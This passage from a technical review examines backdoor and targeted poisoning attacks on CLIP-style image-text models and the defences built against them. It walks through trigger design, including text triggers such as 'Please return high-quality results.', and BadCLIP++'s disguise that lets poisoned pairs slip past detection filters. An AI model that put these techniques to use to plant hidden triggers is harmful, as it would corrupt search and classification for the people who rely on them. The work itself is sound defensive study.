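| CC1M | SafeCLIP | 6.25 | 0 | 0 | 5.47 | 3.43 |
| CC1M | OTCCLIP | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| MSCOCO | none | 68.75 | 31.0 | 67.96 | 92.5 | 11.72 |
| MSCOCO | RoCLIP | 43.75 | 5.63 | 11.5 | 43.6 | 7.2 |
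| MSCOCO | SafeCLIP | 25 | 0.33 | 0 | 36.67 | 2.67 |
| MSCOCO | OTCCLIP | 6.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Visual Genome | none | 75 | 6.9 | 32.84 | 86.97 | 19.96 |
| Visual Genome | RoCLIP | 37.5 | 4.33 | 7.31 | 19.6 | 9.71 |
| Visual Genome | SafeCLIP | 6.25 | 0 | 0 | 6.33 | 0 |
| Visual Genome | OTCCLIP | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The success rates for targeted poisoning are all multiples of 6.25%, which suggests 16 target images, as in the earlier tests. On CC1M, the attack would then have succeeded for 15 images without a defence, nine with RoCLIP, one with SafeCLIP and none with OTCCLIP. The gap between RoCLIP and OTCCLIP is large, but SafeCLIP and OTCCLIP differ by only one image on each of CC1M and Visual Genome, and by three on MSCOCO.

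The clearest advantage over SafeCLIP is against the Blended attack on MSCOCO, where the attack's success rate dropped from 36.67% to 0%. This is a little surprising because Blended's pattern covers the whole image, and comparing regions would seem more likely to help against a small patch.

Zhang and colleagues also give conflicting poison rates for CC1M. They report 0.5% for both kinds of attack on that dataset, but 0.05% for targeted poisoning on every dataset. If 0.5% is right, it could mean a total of 5,000 or 80,000 false pairs, depending on whether the rate covers all 16 targets together or each one separately.

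Without a defence, the success rates on CC1M for the targeted, label-consistent and Blended attacks are identical to those in the SafeCLIP paper, which used poison rates of 0.05% and 0.15%. Zhang and colleagues may have reused some of those figures, in which case the rows of the table describe attacks of different strengths.

### Why RoCLIP did so much worse

In the SafeCLIP paper, RoCLIP reduced targeted poisoning on CC1M to 0%, compared with 56.25% here. Yang and colleagues used a poisoning rate of 0.05%, so if the rate here was 0.5%, it was ten times as high. A higher rate makes it more likely that the false association becomes stronger than the true one, and RoCLIP's matching then helps the attacker.

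But the higher poisoning rate can't be the whole explanation, because Yang and colleagues reported in 2023 that RoCLIP also held the success rate of targeted poisoning to 0% at a poisoning rate of 0.5%, with matching in every second epoch. That run lasted 24 epochs, compared with 32 for OTCCLIP, and RoCLIP weakens with longer training. Zhang and colleagues don't state how long they trained RoCLIP, but if it was also 32 epochs, many of the attacks may have succeeded because of the extra eight. A different learning rate or matching frequency could have had a similar effect.

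The retest therefore shows that RoCLIP can fail badly under some plausible settings, but not that a poison rate of 0.5% is enough to make it fail.

### What the transport matching contributes

Zhang and colleagues removed parts of OTCCLIP one at a time and repeated the targeted attack to find out which parts matter. They probably used the CC1M dataset, since the accuracy figures match those of the CC1M model.

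| Version | Attack success rate | Images, out of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0% | 0 |
| Whole-vector matching instead of transport | 12.5% | 2 |
| Without $\mathcal{L}_{\text{IM}}$ | 0% | 0 |
| Without $\mathcal{L}_{\text{SM}}$ | 0% | 0 |
| Without the contrastive loss | 25% | 4 |

The two added losses had no measurable effect on the defence, though they mostly improved accuracy. Removing the contrastive loss did the most harm, perhaps because it is the only one of the three that pushes mismatched images and captions apart.

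The matching result only weakly supports OTCCLIP's main idea. Two images out of 16 could be due to chance. With whole-vector matching, OTCCLIP is essentially RoCLIP with two extra losses, yet the attack succeeded for only two images, compared with nine for RoCLIP in the main test. Most of the improvement over RoCLIP must therefore come from something other than transport matching.

The two losses together may explain it, since Zhang and colleagues removed only one at a time. Training settings could also be responsible. OTCCLIP's learning rate was 0.00005, a tenth of the rate in the SafeCLIP experiments, and attacks succeeded more often when Zhang and colleagues raised or lowered OTCCLIP's rate. Running RoCLIP with OTCCLIP's exact settings would help separate these explanations.

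### An attacker who knows about the matching

Zhang and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows about OTCCLIP. The attacker has access to the whole dataset and adjusts the trigger over 100 steps to reduce the transport cost between the triggered images and their false captions, so that OTCCLIP would match the images to captions about the attacker's label. The attack never succeeded on MSCOCO or Visual Genome.

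This is a more relevant test than the standard backdoors because it targets the matching rule directly. However, it omits CC1M, where backdoors work best. On the two smaller datasets, even the ordinary patch succeeded on only 31% and 6.9% of test images when the model had no defence. The test also lacks a figure for the adjusted trigger against an undefended model, so that trigger may have been weak.

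### Computing cost

The repeated rescaling makes OTCCLIP slower than RoCLIP, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this could limit its use on very large datasets. In their timings, one epoch took 1 hour 23 minutes with RoCLIP, 2 hours 7 minutes with OTCCLIP and 4 hours 11 minutes with SafeCLIP.

SafeCLIP's training time is hard to reconcile with the measurements of Yang and colleagues, who found that SafeCLIP makes an epoch only about 10% longer than in ordinary training, and RoCLIP about 6% longer. Zhang and colleagues attribute SafeCLIP's slowness to the altered copies of risky images and captions, which nearly double the training data. That would explain a doubling of the time, but not why SafeCLIP took three times as long as RoCLIP, so the two groups probably timed quite different implementations.

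## Attacks that succeed against the pretraining defences, 2025 to 2026

Most tests of RoCLIP, SafeCLIP and OTCCLIP used attacks older than the defences. Those tests showed some failures at high poison rates, but little about how the defences would perform against better-designed attacks. Each defence relies on some expected difference between poisoned and clean pairs, and since late 2025 researchers have published attacks that weaken those differences.

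### Assuming that false captions fit badly

RoCLIP and SafeCLIP can protect a cat photo from false truck captions only if the model keeps rating those captions as a poor match for the photo for some time after it starts learning from image-caption pairs. An attacker can shorten that time by planting more captions or more effective ones.

*ToxicTextCLIP* takes the second route. Most captions mention more than their main subject. "A red truck on a motorway" and "a red truck beside a wedding cake" are both about trucks, but the second also pulls its image slightly towards cakes. The attack therefore selects captions whose background, meaning everything apart from the class itself, suits the attacker's label. There are often too few existing captions to choose from, since more than half of ImageNet's 1,000 classes had fewer than 30 in a collection of a million. The method therefore also generates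 new captions, which clustered more tightly around the class than the originals did.

Tighter clustering helps because the captions then pull in nearly the same direction. If $n$ caption vectors of magnitude 1 have an average similarity of $c$ to one another, the magnitude of their average is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1+(n-1)c}{n}}$$

With 35 captions and an invented similarity of 0.3, this comes to 0.57. Raising the similarity to 0.6 gives 0.78, so the same number of captions pulls the photo about 38% harder in their common direction.

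The new captions are no more related to cats than the old ones, so a poisoned pair starts out just as badly matched, but it probably becomes well matched sooner. Once the photo is closer to trucks than to cats, RoCLIP's matching helps the attacker. SafeCLIP's slow pass has a similar weakness because it relies on clean cat pairs outweighing the false captions.

The attacker in these experiments knew nothing about the victim's model and prepared the captions with OpenAI's public CLIP. The researchers trained ResNet-50 models for 10 epochs on a million pairs from CC3M and, separately, a million from YFCC. They chose 24 target images and planted 35 captions for each, a poison rate of 0.0035% for one target or 0.084% for all of them. For comparison, they repeated the attack with captions from the 2022 method of Yang, He and colleagues, which pays no attention to background. The table gives success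 rates on CC3M, in per cent, together with those of two attacks that put a trigger in the text:

| Attack | No defence | RoCLIP | SafeCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted, 2022 captions | 62.50 | 33.33 | 25.00 |
| Targeted, ToxicTextCLIP captions | 95.83 | 70.83 | 64.17 |
| Word trigger, random captions | 72.13 | 37.85 | 13.63 |
| Word trigger, ToxicTextCLIP captions | 92.66 | 48.21 | 29.72 |
| Sentence trigger, random captions | 64.41 | 57.82 | 20.17 |
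| Sentence trigger, ToxicTextCLIP captions | 98.68 | 91.15 | 60.96 |

Against RoCLIP, the better captions raised the number of mislabelled targets from 8 to 17 out of 24, a large difference even for so few images. The 64.17% success rate against SafeCLIP can't be exactly right, because 15 of 24 images would be 62.50% and 16 would be 66.67%. Either count is far above the 6 images mislabelled with the older captions. On YFCC, the attack with the better captions succeeded for 91.67% of targets without a defence, 75.00% with RoCLIP and 54.17% with SafeCLIP.

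Choosing captions and generating them both seem to matter. With either step removed, the attack succeeded against RoCLIP for 14 or 15 targets.

The paper doesn't report how many poisoned pairs entered SafeCLIP's safe set, which would be the most direct evidence of why the defence failed. Faster learning is a plausible explanation, since the attack had already reached 50% by the second epoch without a defence. But the results would look the same if SafeCLIP's filter had simply worked badly in this test.

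### Assuming that triggers are in images

RoCLIP and SafeCLIP work against backdoors partly because they crop and recolour images, which damages a small trigger patch. These changes don't affect a trigger in the caption. Text also tends to stay the same when it is copied across the web, whereas websites often resize and compress images.

A text-trigger attack aims to make any search containing the trigger return images of a chosen class. *ToxicTextCLIP* used boats as the class, pairing boat photos with captions about other things and adding the trigger to each caption, so that the captions had only the trigger in common. One trigger was the rare word "zx", planted in 100 pairs (20 photos with five captions each). The other was the sentence "Please return high-quality results.", planted using 50 photos.

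The test measured how often a boat image came first in the search results when the trigger was added to MSCOCO captions. In a model trained without an attack, this happened 0.38% of the time. With the sentence trigger, it happened 98.68% of the time without a defence, 91.15% with RoCLIP and 60.96% with SafeCLIP.

The word trigger did much worse against both defences. Their random changes to captions can delete "zx" completely but leave most of a sentence intact. This would explain why RoCLIP halved the success of the word trigger but hardly affected the sentence trigger. The sentence trigger also had more photos behind it, which may have contributed. Even so, the word trigger put a boat among the first ten results 68% of the time with SafeCLIP.

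The sentence is also the more worrying trigger in practice, because a user could well ask for high-quality results, or a company could add such a phrase to every query, while hardly anyone types "zx" by accident.

Checking the captions alone may not help much. ONION, a filter that looks for words that don't fit a text, found only about 3.2% of the captions with the sentence trigger. The attack's captions were also more fluent than the original web captions, as measured by how well a language model could predict them.

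The sentence trigger's high success rate against SafeCLIP is puzzling. The poisoned examples pair a boat photo with a caption about something else, so SafeCLIP should have put most of them in the risky set, about as easily as it would a cat photo with a truck caption. The high success rate may therefore have more to do with how the researchers ran SafeCLIP than with the trigger being in the text.

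### A short run for SafeCLIP

The researchers trained with both defences for 10 epochs. SafeCLIP normally runs for 48. Its first five epochs use no image-caption pairs, and the sixth is the slow pass. If the researchers kept that schedule, they had about four epochs left to train on the safe and risky sets. The safe set would have grown from roughly 11% of the data to 14%, but it should end above half.

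A short run doesn't clearly favour the attack or the defence. It gives poisoned pairs fewer chances to enter the safe set and less time to do harm, but it also gives the model less time to learn to recognise false captions. The learning rate may have been a bigger problem. The undefended models started at 0.00005, a tenth of SafeCLIP's usual rate. If SafeCLIP used the same rate, five warm-up epochs may not have organised the images and captions well enough for its filter to work.

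The results for the older captions suggest that something did go wrong with this version of SafeCLIP. With 35 of those captions per target, the model mislabelled 6 of 24 targets. In Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman's tests on CC1M, SafeCLIP stopped all 16 targeted attacks, apparently with 500 captions each. If both versions of SafeCLIP were equally good, a gap at least this large would arise by chance only about 3% of the time, even before allowing for the larger number of captions, which should have made the earlier attacks harder to stop. The newer paper doesn't report the defended models' accuracy on clean images, so it is hard to judge whether its version of SafeCLIP had trained properly.

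It was therefore not a fair test of the full SafeCLIP method, and 64% is a poor estimate of how often that method would fail. The comparison between the two sets of captions is more reliable because both were tested against the same version of the defence. The result for RoCLIP is also more convincing. RoCLIP gets weaker with longer training, so a run of only 10 epochs should have made the attack harder.

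### Assuming that poisoned pairs stand out

SafeCLIP and filters applied before training work only if poisoned pairs look different from clean ones. *BadCLIP++* (Liang, Jing and colleagues, 2026) tries to remove that difference. It extends BadCLIP, a 2024 backdoor attack by an overlapping team. BadCLIP tunes its trigger on a public CLIP model instead of using a fixed pattern.

BadCLIP++ keeps the original text of each poisoned caption and adds a phrase about the attacker's target class, so the caption still describes its image. The trigger resembles QR codes, which are common in photos. The attack also tunes the trigger so that the model's embeddings of triggered images are close to each other and to those of real photos of the target class. If the target class is bananas, a triggered dog photo has an embedding similar to that of a banana photo, and its caption mentions both the dog and bananas.

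When Liang and colleagues added this disguise to the original BadCLIP by changing only the captions, its success rate fell from 98.81% to 63.22%. Using the better trigger and carefully choosing which pairs to poison raised it to 98.92%.

In the paper's tests, the disguise worked against two defences. The PSBD filter flags images whose predicted labels shift when the model undergoes small random changes. When set to flag half of all clean images, it flagged 94.2% of images with an ordinary patch but only 0.3% of those from BadCLIP++. UBT, which picks out suspicious pairs and makes the model unlearn them, cut the success rates of twelve older attacks to 4.33% or less, but BadCLIP++ still succeeded 98.67% of the time.

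The results for RoCLIP and SafeCLIP are very different from each other. The table gives attack success rates and zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet, in per cent:

| Backdoor | Success, no defence | Success, RoCLIP | Accuracy, RoCLIP | Success, SafeCLIP | Accuracy, SafeCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 58.32 | – | 20.94 |
| BadNet | 97.00 | 91.06 | 57.90 | 0.11 | 19.25 |
| Blended | 99.62 | 88.81 | 57.95 | 0.00 | 17.41 |
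| WaNet | 98.37 | 63.46 | 57.99 | 0.02 | 17.35 |
| BadCLIP | 98.81 | 90.13 | 57.91 | 0.12 | 16.34 |
| BadCLIP++ | 99.99 | 97.05 | 57.03 | 0.37 | 15.21 |

BadCLIP++ kept a success rate of 97% to 100% against RoCLIP, UBT and Anti-Backdoor Learning, but SafeCLIP reduced it to 0.37%. Liang and colleagues nevertheless write that the attack keeps a rate of 97% to 100% against strong defences of this kind. In the abstract, they report a rate above 99.90% under all nineteen defences in the study, but the paper's own figures for RoCLIP and SafeCLIP are lower.

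All of these models started from OpenAI's pretrained ResNet-50 model and were fine-tuned on 500,000 pairs from CC3M, of which 1,500 (0.3%) were poisoned, all for one backdoor. RoCLIP and SafeCLIP ran for 10 epochs at a learning rate of 0.000001, although they were designed for training a model from scratch.

SafeCLIP lowered the accuracy of OpenAI's model from 59.69% to 20.94%, even on data without any poison, probably because the model had already been trained. A finished model already connects images with captions, and SafeCLIP's warm-up trains the image and text sides separately, which can weaken that connection. Bansal and colleagues had seen accuracy drop when they fine-tuned without the contrastive loss. After the warm-up, SafeCLIP uses only part of the data to repair the connection. A model trained from scratch has no such connection for the warm-up to damage.

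The same damage makes SafeCLIP's success against BadCLIP++ less impressive, because the defence may have destroyed the backdoor along with much of what the model had learned about ordinary images, rather than separating the poisoned pairs correctly. BadCLIP++ still has not beaten SafeCLIP, so the evidence that poisoned pairs can pass as clean comes from PSBD and UBT.

RoCLIP's failure is limited evidence of BadCLIP++'s strength, because the plain BadNet patch also succeeded 91% of the time against RoCLIP here, only six points less often than BadCLIP++. RoCLIP had stopped such patches when training from scratch. It may work poorly in fine-tuning, since a pretrained model recognises small visual patterns from the first epoch and may learn the trigger before RoCLIP's matching can interfere. The poison rate was also twenty times that of the patch attack in the original RoCLIP experiments.

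BadCLIP++ can also use two extra losses during training to preserve the backdoor while the rest of the model changes. These require an attacker who controls the training run, such as someone who publishes a poisoned model for others to download, which is more power than the usual threat model allows. After CleanCLIP's repair with clean pairs, the full attack had a success rate of 99.98%, compared with 81.13% without the extra losses and 17.13% for an ordinary patch. An attacker who could only plant data would get the 81.13% rate.

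A short calculation suggests why clean training removes so little of this backdoor. Let $u$ be the vector from the average photo of other classes to the average banana photo, and $\Delta$ the vector from the average banana photo to the average triggered image. Clean training moves banana photos in the direction $u$, while the backdoor needs triggered images to move in the direction $u+\Delta$. These directions satisfy

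$$\langle u,\,u+\Delta\rangle \;\ge\; \lVert u\rVert\,(\lVert u\rVert-\lVert\Delta\rVert)$$

The right side is positive whenever the triggered images are closer to the bananas than the other classes are. Clean training then doesn't oppose the backdoor, because anything that keeps bananas near banana captions keeps the triggered images there too. Liang and colleagues prove a similar result for the model's weights, under stricter conditions and for small training steps.

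The BadCLIP++ paper also measured the angle between the clean and backdoor updates. The clean update favoured the backdoor in 75% of batches for BadCLIP++ and 42% for the original BadCLIP. The average cosine for BadCLIP++ was only 0.035, so the two updates were almost at right angles. Clean training seems to have little effect on the backdoor, strengthening it slightly at most.

### Assuming that zero-shot tests capture the risk

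Most of the success rates for RoCLIP and SafeCLIP come from zero-shot classification. But people also use CLIP-style models to search for images, rank results and supply image vectors to other classifiers.

In June 2026, Xiang, Yang and Jiang (2026), in *Beyond Native Success*, audited how backdoored models behave in these other uses. They reproduced five attacks on OpenAI's finished ViT-B/32 model, without RoCLIP or SafeCLIP, and then tested each poisoned model in several ways without changing it. The main tests used CIFAR-10, whose ten classes make a random guess right 10% of the time. Two of the attacks share the name BadCLIP: the one by Liang and colleagues, and a separate 2024 attack by Bai and colleagues. BadEncoder, from 2022, tampers with the image encoder directly. Success rates were, in per cent:

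| Attack | Zero-shot classification | Classifier on reused image vectors | Image-text search |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadEncoder | 99.98 | 99.96 | 0.01 |
| Carlini and Terzis's backdoor | 100 | 100 | 0.01 |
| BadCLIP (Liang) | 99.94 | 99.92 | 0.01 |
| BadCLIP (Bai) | 9.73 | 100 | 0.10 |
| ToxicTextCLIP | 9.71 | not applicable | 0.09 |

The first three attacks work almost perfectly in classification and hardly at all in search. Xiang and colleagues combined poisoned encoders with clean ones to find out which encoder contains the backdoor. A poisoned image encoder with a clean text encoder still gave the attacker's label more than 99.9% of the time for all three attacks. The rate fell to about 10%, no better than chance, when only the text encoder was poisoned. Anyone who reuses only the image encoder from such a model therefore also gets the backdoor.

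Bai's attack shows that an ordinary zero-shot test can miss a backdoor. The attack needs both an image trigger and a text prompt that the attacker has trained, so it succeeds only at chance in that test. It succeeded 100% of the time when the later classifier used both, and 10% of the time with either one alone.

The audit's near-zero attack success rates in image search are harder to trust. They probably reflect how the audit built its attacks and search test, and don't mean that image search is safe. In Ishmam and Thomas's search tests, a patch had nearly always worked on an undefended model. Liang and colleagues also tested search, after fine-tuning their poisoned models on MSCOCO with CleanCLIP. The original BadCLIP still put the target first in 58.90% of triggered searches, and BadCLIP++ did so in 96.62%.

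Results also conflict on whether backdoors survive when a new classifier reuses the image vectors. In the audit, they transferred almost without loss. In Liang and colleagues' tests, the plain patch's success rate fell from 97.00% in zero-shot classification on ImageNet to 0.19% with a linear probe, and Blended's fell from 99.62% to 0.01%. BadCLIP kept a rate of 76.00% with the probe, and BadCLIP++ kept 87.43%. One likely reason for the conflict is that the audit used CIFAR-10 for both the attack and the later classifier, so both had the same target class. Liang and colleagues poisoned web captions and then trained the probe on a different dataset. To fool the probe, their triggers also had to move image vectors close to those of real bananas, which BadCLIP and BadCLIP++ are designed to do.

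Attacks can succeed much less often when the trigger is printed. Liang and colleagues tested three attacks on photographs of real objects with printed triggers. BadCLIP++ succeeded on 65.03% of the photos and the BadNet patch on 17.86%. The original BadCLIP, which had succeeded on 98.81% of digital images, succeeded on none. In zero-shot tests on digital images, the three attacks' success rates were within three percentage points of one another.

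The audit provides little evidence about ToxicTextCLIP because its copy of the attack was weak from the start. In the attack's own search test, a target image appeared among the first five results only 7.5% of the time, and 21.5% in the best of eight versions. The original paper reported at least 98.87% on CC3M for both text triggers. Xiang and colleagues started with an already trained OpenAI model, which may be much harder to change with a few captions than a model trained from scratch. Tests of TraceGuard, a filter that removes pairs before training, have also produced conflicting results for this attack.

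Xiang and colleagues then built a stronger text backdoor, BadTextTower, by changing the text encoder's weights. The attacker publishes a tampered model instead of planting training pairs, so RoCLIP and SafeCLIP could not stop the attack. When the query contained the trigger, a search for cars returned aeroplanes. On MSCOCO, adding the trigger raised the share of queries whose top result was an aeroplane by 52.5 percentage points.

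They also used the model to choose the best picture from sets made by an untampered image generator. A clean CLIP model given an ordinary query chose the attacker's target 24.8% of the time, while the poisoned model given a query with the trigger chose it every time. A classifier that used only the poisoned model's image vectors gave the attacker's label in 0.17% of cases, so a test that used only image triggers would not have detected the poisoning.

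## Removing suspicious pairs before training, 2025 to 2026

A trainer can also clean the dataset once and then train on what is left with the ordinary contrastive loss. The cleaned data can be used to train any model without changing the training code. The first filter of this kind, from 2022, used a clean CLIP model to drop pairs whose image and caption had low similarity.

Every filter needs an encoder to turn images and captions into vectors, so the result depends on which encoder is used and whether it is clean. Huang and colleagues train the encoder on the suspect data and rely on it to learn the poison. Two filters from 2026, CASCADE and TraceGuard, use public pretrained encoders such as OpenAI's CLIP on the assumption that they are clean, although OpenAI also trained CLIP on unchecked web data.

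### Poisoned images as outliers

In February 2025, Huang and colleagues found that backdoored images are easy to detect using a model that has already learned the backdoor. Such a model gives similar vectors to a dog photo and a beach photo that share a trigger, and these vectors are far from those of ordinary dogs and beaches. Poisoned pairs are also rare enough that, at a poison rate of 0.01%, a random batch of 2,048 pairs contains one less than a fifth of the time. A triggered image's nearest neighbours in its batch are therefore usually clean images with distant vectors, whereas an ordinary dog photo has other dogs nearby.

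Let $d_k(q)$ be the distance from image $q$ to its $k$-th nearest neighbour in the batch, with $k=16$ by default. The simplified local outlier factor compares this distance with the same distance for each of the neighbours:

$$\text{SLOF}(q)=\frac1k\sum_{o\in \text{NN}_k(q)}\frac{d_k(q)}{d_k(o)}$$

If the distance is 1.0 for a triggered image and 0.5 for each of its neighbours, every ratio is 2 and so is the score, while an ordinary image scores about 1. Dimensionality-aware outlier detection (DAO) refines this by raising each ratio to the power of the estimated number of dimensions around that neighbour. With three dimensions, the score of 2 becomes 8. The exponent accounts for volume growing faster with distance in higher dimensions, where the same ratio of distances means a larger difference in density.

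With a ResNet-50 trained on CC3M, DAO rated a random poisoned pair as more suspicious than a random clean one at least 97% of the time for all ten attacks. Huang and colleagues then removed the 10% of pairs with the highest scores and trained a new model from scratch. Attack success rates, in per cent, were:

| Attack | Planted share of all pairs | Before filtering | After filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
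| Patch | 0.01% | 100 | 0 |
| Label-consistent | 0.07% | 95.0 | 0 |
| Blended | 0.1% | 75.9 | 0.6 |
| WaNet | 0.1% | 83.8 | 0.5 |
| Photo filter as trigger | 0.1% | 78.7 | 9.6 |
| Three triggers, one label | 0.1% | 79.5 | 0.6 |
| Three triggers, several labels | 0.1% | 74.7 | 15.0 |
| Targeted, one image | 0.01% | 100 | 0 |

Adding a loss that compares images with their nearest neighbours during retraining reduced the success rates of the two remaining attacks to 0.3% or less. Users don't need to know the poison rate to apply the filter, but they do have to choose how much data to remove. Removing 1% was enough for the patch attack.

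The rarity of poisoned pairs can't fully explain why the method works. At a poison rate of 5%, a batch of 2,048 contains about 100 triggered images, so all 16 neighbours of a triggered image could be triggered too. DAO still ranked the pairs almost perfectly at that rate. It failed at 10%, but raising $k$, the number of neighbours, to 256 fixed that.

The method also depends on the scoring model learning the attack. With a vision transformer as the scorer, the label-consistent attack succeeded on only 19% of test images, and DAO's ranking score for it fell to 71%. Huang and colleagues suggest scoring with a ResNet-50, whichever model is trained afterwards. They did not test whether a backdoor might be too weak for the scoring model to learn but strong enough for a larger final model. Carlini and Terzis had found that larger models are easier to backdoor.

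Scoring CC3M took 15 minutes on four A100 GPUs. Training the scoring model took about 100 GPU-hours, roughly as much as training the final model.

Huang and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows about the filter and adds a term to the training loss to lower the outlier scores of poisoned images. Detection improved slightly. But this attack requires control of the training run, which a data poisoner does not have. They did not test the more realistic attack of designing a trigger whose images lie among real photos of the target class.

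### The birthday cake in CC3M

Huang and colleagues then ran their filter on CC3M without adding any poisoned pairs. Many of the highest-scoring images were placeholders for photos that were no longer on the web, still paired with the old captions. A model learns nothing useful from such pairs, which helps explain why removing 10% of the data lowered zero-shot accuracy by at most one point.

The data also contained 798 similar images with the same caption, "the birthday cake with candles in the form of number icon". They make up about 0.03% of the data, three times the poison rate of the patch attack. Nobody seems to have planted them to attack a model, but a model could learn them the same way it learns a backdoor.

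To check, the researchers searched for a small pattern that would move any image towards the cake caption when pasted onto it. The pattern they recovered worked on 92.38% of ImageNet test images with their own model, and on 98.92% with a public ResNet-50 from OpenCLIP, an open-source version of CLIP. OpenCLIP had trained that model on a larger web dataset, CC12M, so the accidental backdoor was not limited to their own experiment.

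An optimised pattern can fool a model that has no backdoor, so the researchers repeated the search with a caption about great white sharks. The two resulting patterns worked on 45.37% and 13.09% of images. The comparison is slightly unfair, because the cake search started from one of the cake images and the shark searches started from random noise. Even so, the cake results are high enough that an accidental backdoor is the most likely explanation, which is a reason not to assume that a public encoder is clean.

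### CASCADE and its guarantee

A low similarity between an image and its caption is a poor sign of poison on its own, since many honest web captions describe their images loosely. In August 2026, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities Fail to Tango*, proposed comparing each caption with the caption the image ought to have. Their filter, CASCADE, passes the image vector $x$ through part of an existing captioning model, which produces the vector $\hat t$ of a generated caption. With all vectors scaled to magnitude 1 and $t$ as the vector of the actual caption, the consistency score is

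$$\Delta=\big|\langle x,\hat t\rangle-\langle x,t\rangle\big|$$

If a cat photo has a similarity of 0.30 to its generated caption and 0.05 to a planted truck caption, $\Delta$ is 0.25. For a blurry beach photo, the two similarities might be only 0.18 and 0.15, so $\Delta$ is 0.03. The old filter would compute a fairly low similarity for both photos, while CASCADE computes a large gap for the cat photo and a small one for the beach photo.

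CASCADE fits a mixture of three bell curves to the scores. It counts a pair as clean if the pair has a probability above 0.8 of belonging to the curve with the smallest gaps. It uses the 100 pairs with the largest gaps as a reference set of presumed poison. Most of the remaining pairs are not poisoned, and a model that Chen and colleagues trained without them lost about half its accuracy, so a second stage has to sort them.

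That stage uses only captions. Most backdoor attacks give every poisoned image a caption about the same thing, so the captions resemble one another. For each undecided caption, CASCADE computes $\alpha$, which is 1 minus its average similarity to the reference captions. It does the same for each reference caption, leaving that caption out of its own average. With $q=100$ reference captions, the conformal p-value is

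$$p=\frac{1+\#\{i:\alpha_i\ge\alpha\}}{q+1}$$

CASCADE keeps a pair if $p$ is no greater than a chosen level $\varepsilon$. If 60 reference captions have an $\alpha$ at least as large as that of the caption in question, $p$ is 61/101, or about 0.60, and CASCADE removes the pair. If none do, $p$ is 1/101 and CASCADE keeps it.

The method comes with a proof that a poisoned pair passes this test with probability at most $\varepsilon$. The proof assumes that the pair and the reference set are exchangeable, meaning that they behave like random draws from the same pool of poisoned pairs. This isn't quite true, because CASCADE picks the most badly mismatched pairs as its reference. A subtler poisoned pair, the kind an attacker would want to plant, may differ from them. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the selection breaks the assumption, but argue that it holds well enough because 92% to 98%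 of the reference pairs were poisoned.

Even if the assumption held exactly, the guarantee would not cover poisoned pairs that the first stage had already accepted as clean. It also doesn't limit how many unpoisoned pairs the filter discards, and even a small $\varepsilon$ may let through enough poisoned pairs for a backdoor to work. If 0.5% of CC3M were poisoned for one backdoor, it would contain about 16,600 poisoned pairs. A filter that missed 5% of them would leave 830, and Carlini and Terzis's backdoor succeeded half the time with 300. Chen and colleagues did not test the filter on a dataset with no poison, where the reference set would consist entirely of unpoisoned pairs.

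In tests with five backdoors at poisoning rates from 0.3% to 0.6%, the filter did better than the guarantee requires, catching at least 98% of the poisoned pairs. To catch all of them across nine attacks, CASCADE had to flag an average of 5.79% of the clean pairs. In the full CC3M, that is about 191,000 clean pairs, or 11 or 12 for every poisoned one. The number ranges from about 106,000 for Blended to 510,000 for BadCLIP. These figures use a threshold that only someone who knew which pairs were poisoned could set exactly.

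DAO needed to flag 7.85% on average in the same tests, so CASCADE's lead over it is modest. CASCADE's lead over SafeCLIP's filter is harder to judge, because four of the false-positive rates listed for SafeCLIP are identical to ones that Huang and colleagues had published for catching 95% of the poison rather than all of it.

After filtering, the average attack success rate fell from 80.37% to 0.12%. The models scored about 58% on ImageNet, far higher than models trained on CC3M alone, so Chen and colleagues were evidently fine-tuning a pretrained CLIP model. The detection results don't depend on this choice, but the attack success rates may differ for a model trained from scratch.

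Chen and colleagues also built attacks against both stages. They tuned a trigger so that triggered images resembled the target class, and replaced the template captions with varied descriptions. The filter then had to flag 11.38% of clean pairs to catch all the poison. This weakened the filter, but it still reduced the attack's success rate from 78.69% of test images without a defence to 11.03%. They did not test BadCLIP++, which would be harder for a method that looks for captions that don't fit, because its captions still describe their images.

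### TraceGuard's argument from reinforcement

An attacker can make any single pair look legitimate, but Li, Xiao and colleagues argue in *TraceGuard* (September 2026) that the planted pairs' combined effect on the model is harder to hide. A few hundred planted pairs must outweigh a very large number of clean ones, so they have to push the model in the same direction.

Let $J$ measure how strongly the model behaves as the attacker wants, and let $\kappa$ be the increase in $J$ that the attack needs. Let $\epsilon$ be the poison rate and $z$ a pattern that poisoned pairs share, such as a trigger or a phrase. To first order,

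$$\Delta J = R+\epsilon\sum_{z}I(z)\ge\kappa \quad\Rightarrow\quad \max_z I(z)\ge\frac{\kappa-|R|}{\epsilon\,|\mathcal Z|}$$

where $I(z)$ is the combined push of the pairs that share $z$, $|\mathcal Z|$ is the number of patterns, and $R$ is everything the approximation leaves out. If $R$ is smaller than $\kappa$, at least one pattern must have a positive push, and the fewer pairs the attacker plants, the stronger it has to be.

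Two pairs reinforce each other when their gradients agree. For a linear layer with input $h_i$ and output gradient $\delta_i$,

$$\langle g_i,g_j\rangle=\langle h_i,h_j\rangle\,\langle\delta_i,\delta_j\rangle$$

so the pairs must have similar inputs to that layer and also push its output the same way. RoCLIP relies on the same effect among clean pairs, which help one another learn.

The inequality is close to saying that a successful attack must have an effect. It doesn't show that a filter can see that effect in the data before training, and Li and colleagues present this second step as a prediction to test. Their filter looks for six signs of it, using OpenAI's ViT-B/32 and each pair's ten nearest neighbours:

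| Feature | What it measures | Suspicious if |
|---|---|---|
| Image-to-text support | whether images like this one have captions like this one | low |
| Text-to-image support | whether captions like this one have images like this one | low |
| Neighbour disagreement | whether going from image neighbours to text neighbours leads to the same pairs as the reverse order | high |
| Support gap | how much closer the neighbours are in one modality than in the other | high |
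| Phrase frequency | how often the caption's most repeated phrase occurs in the dataset | high |
| Erasure gain | how much better the caption fits its image's neighbours after deleting one phrase | high |

A cat photo captioned "a red truck" would have low image-to-text support, because similar photos have captions about cats. A BadCLIP++ caption that mentions a dog and then bananas might fit much better if the banana phrase were deleted.

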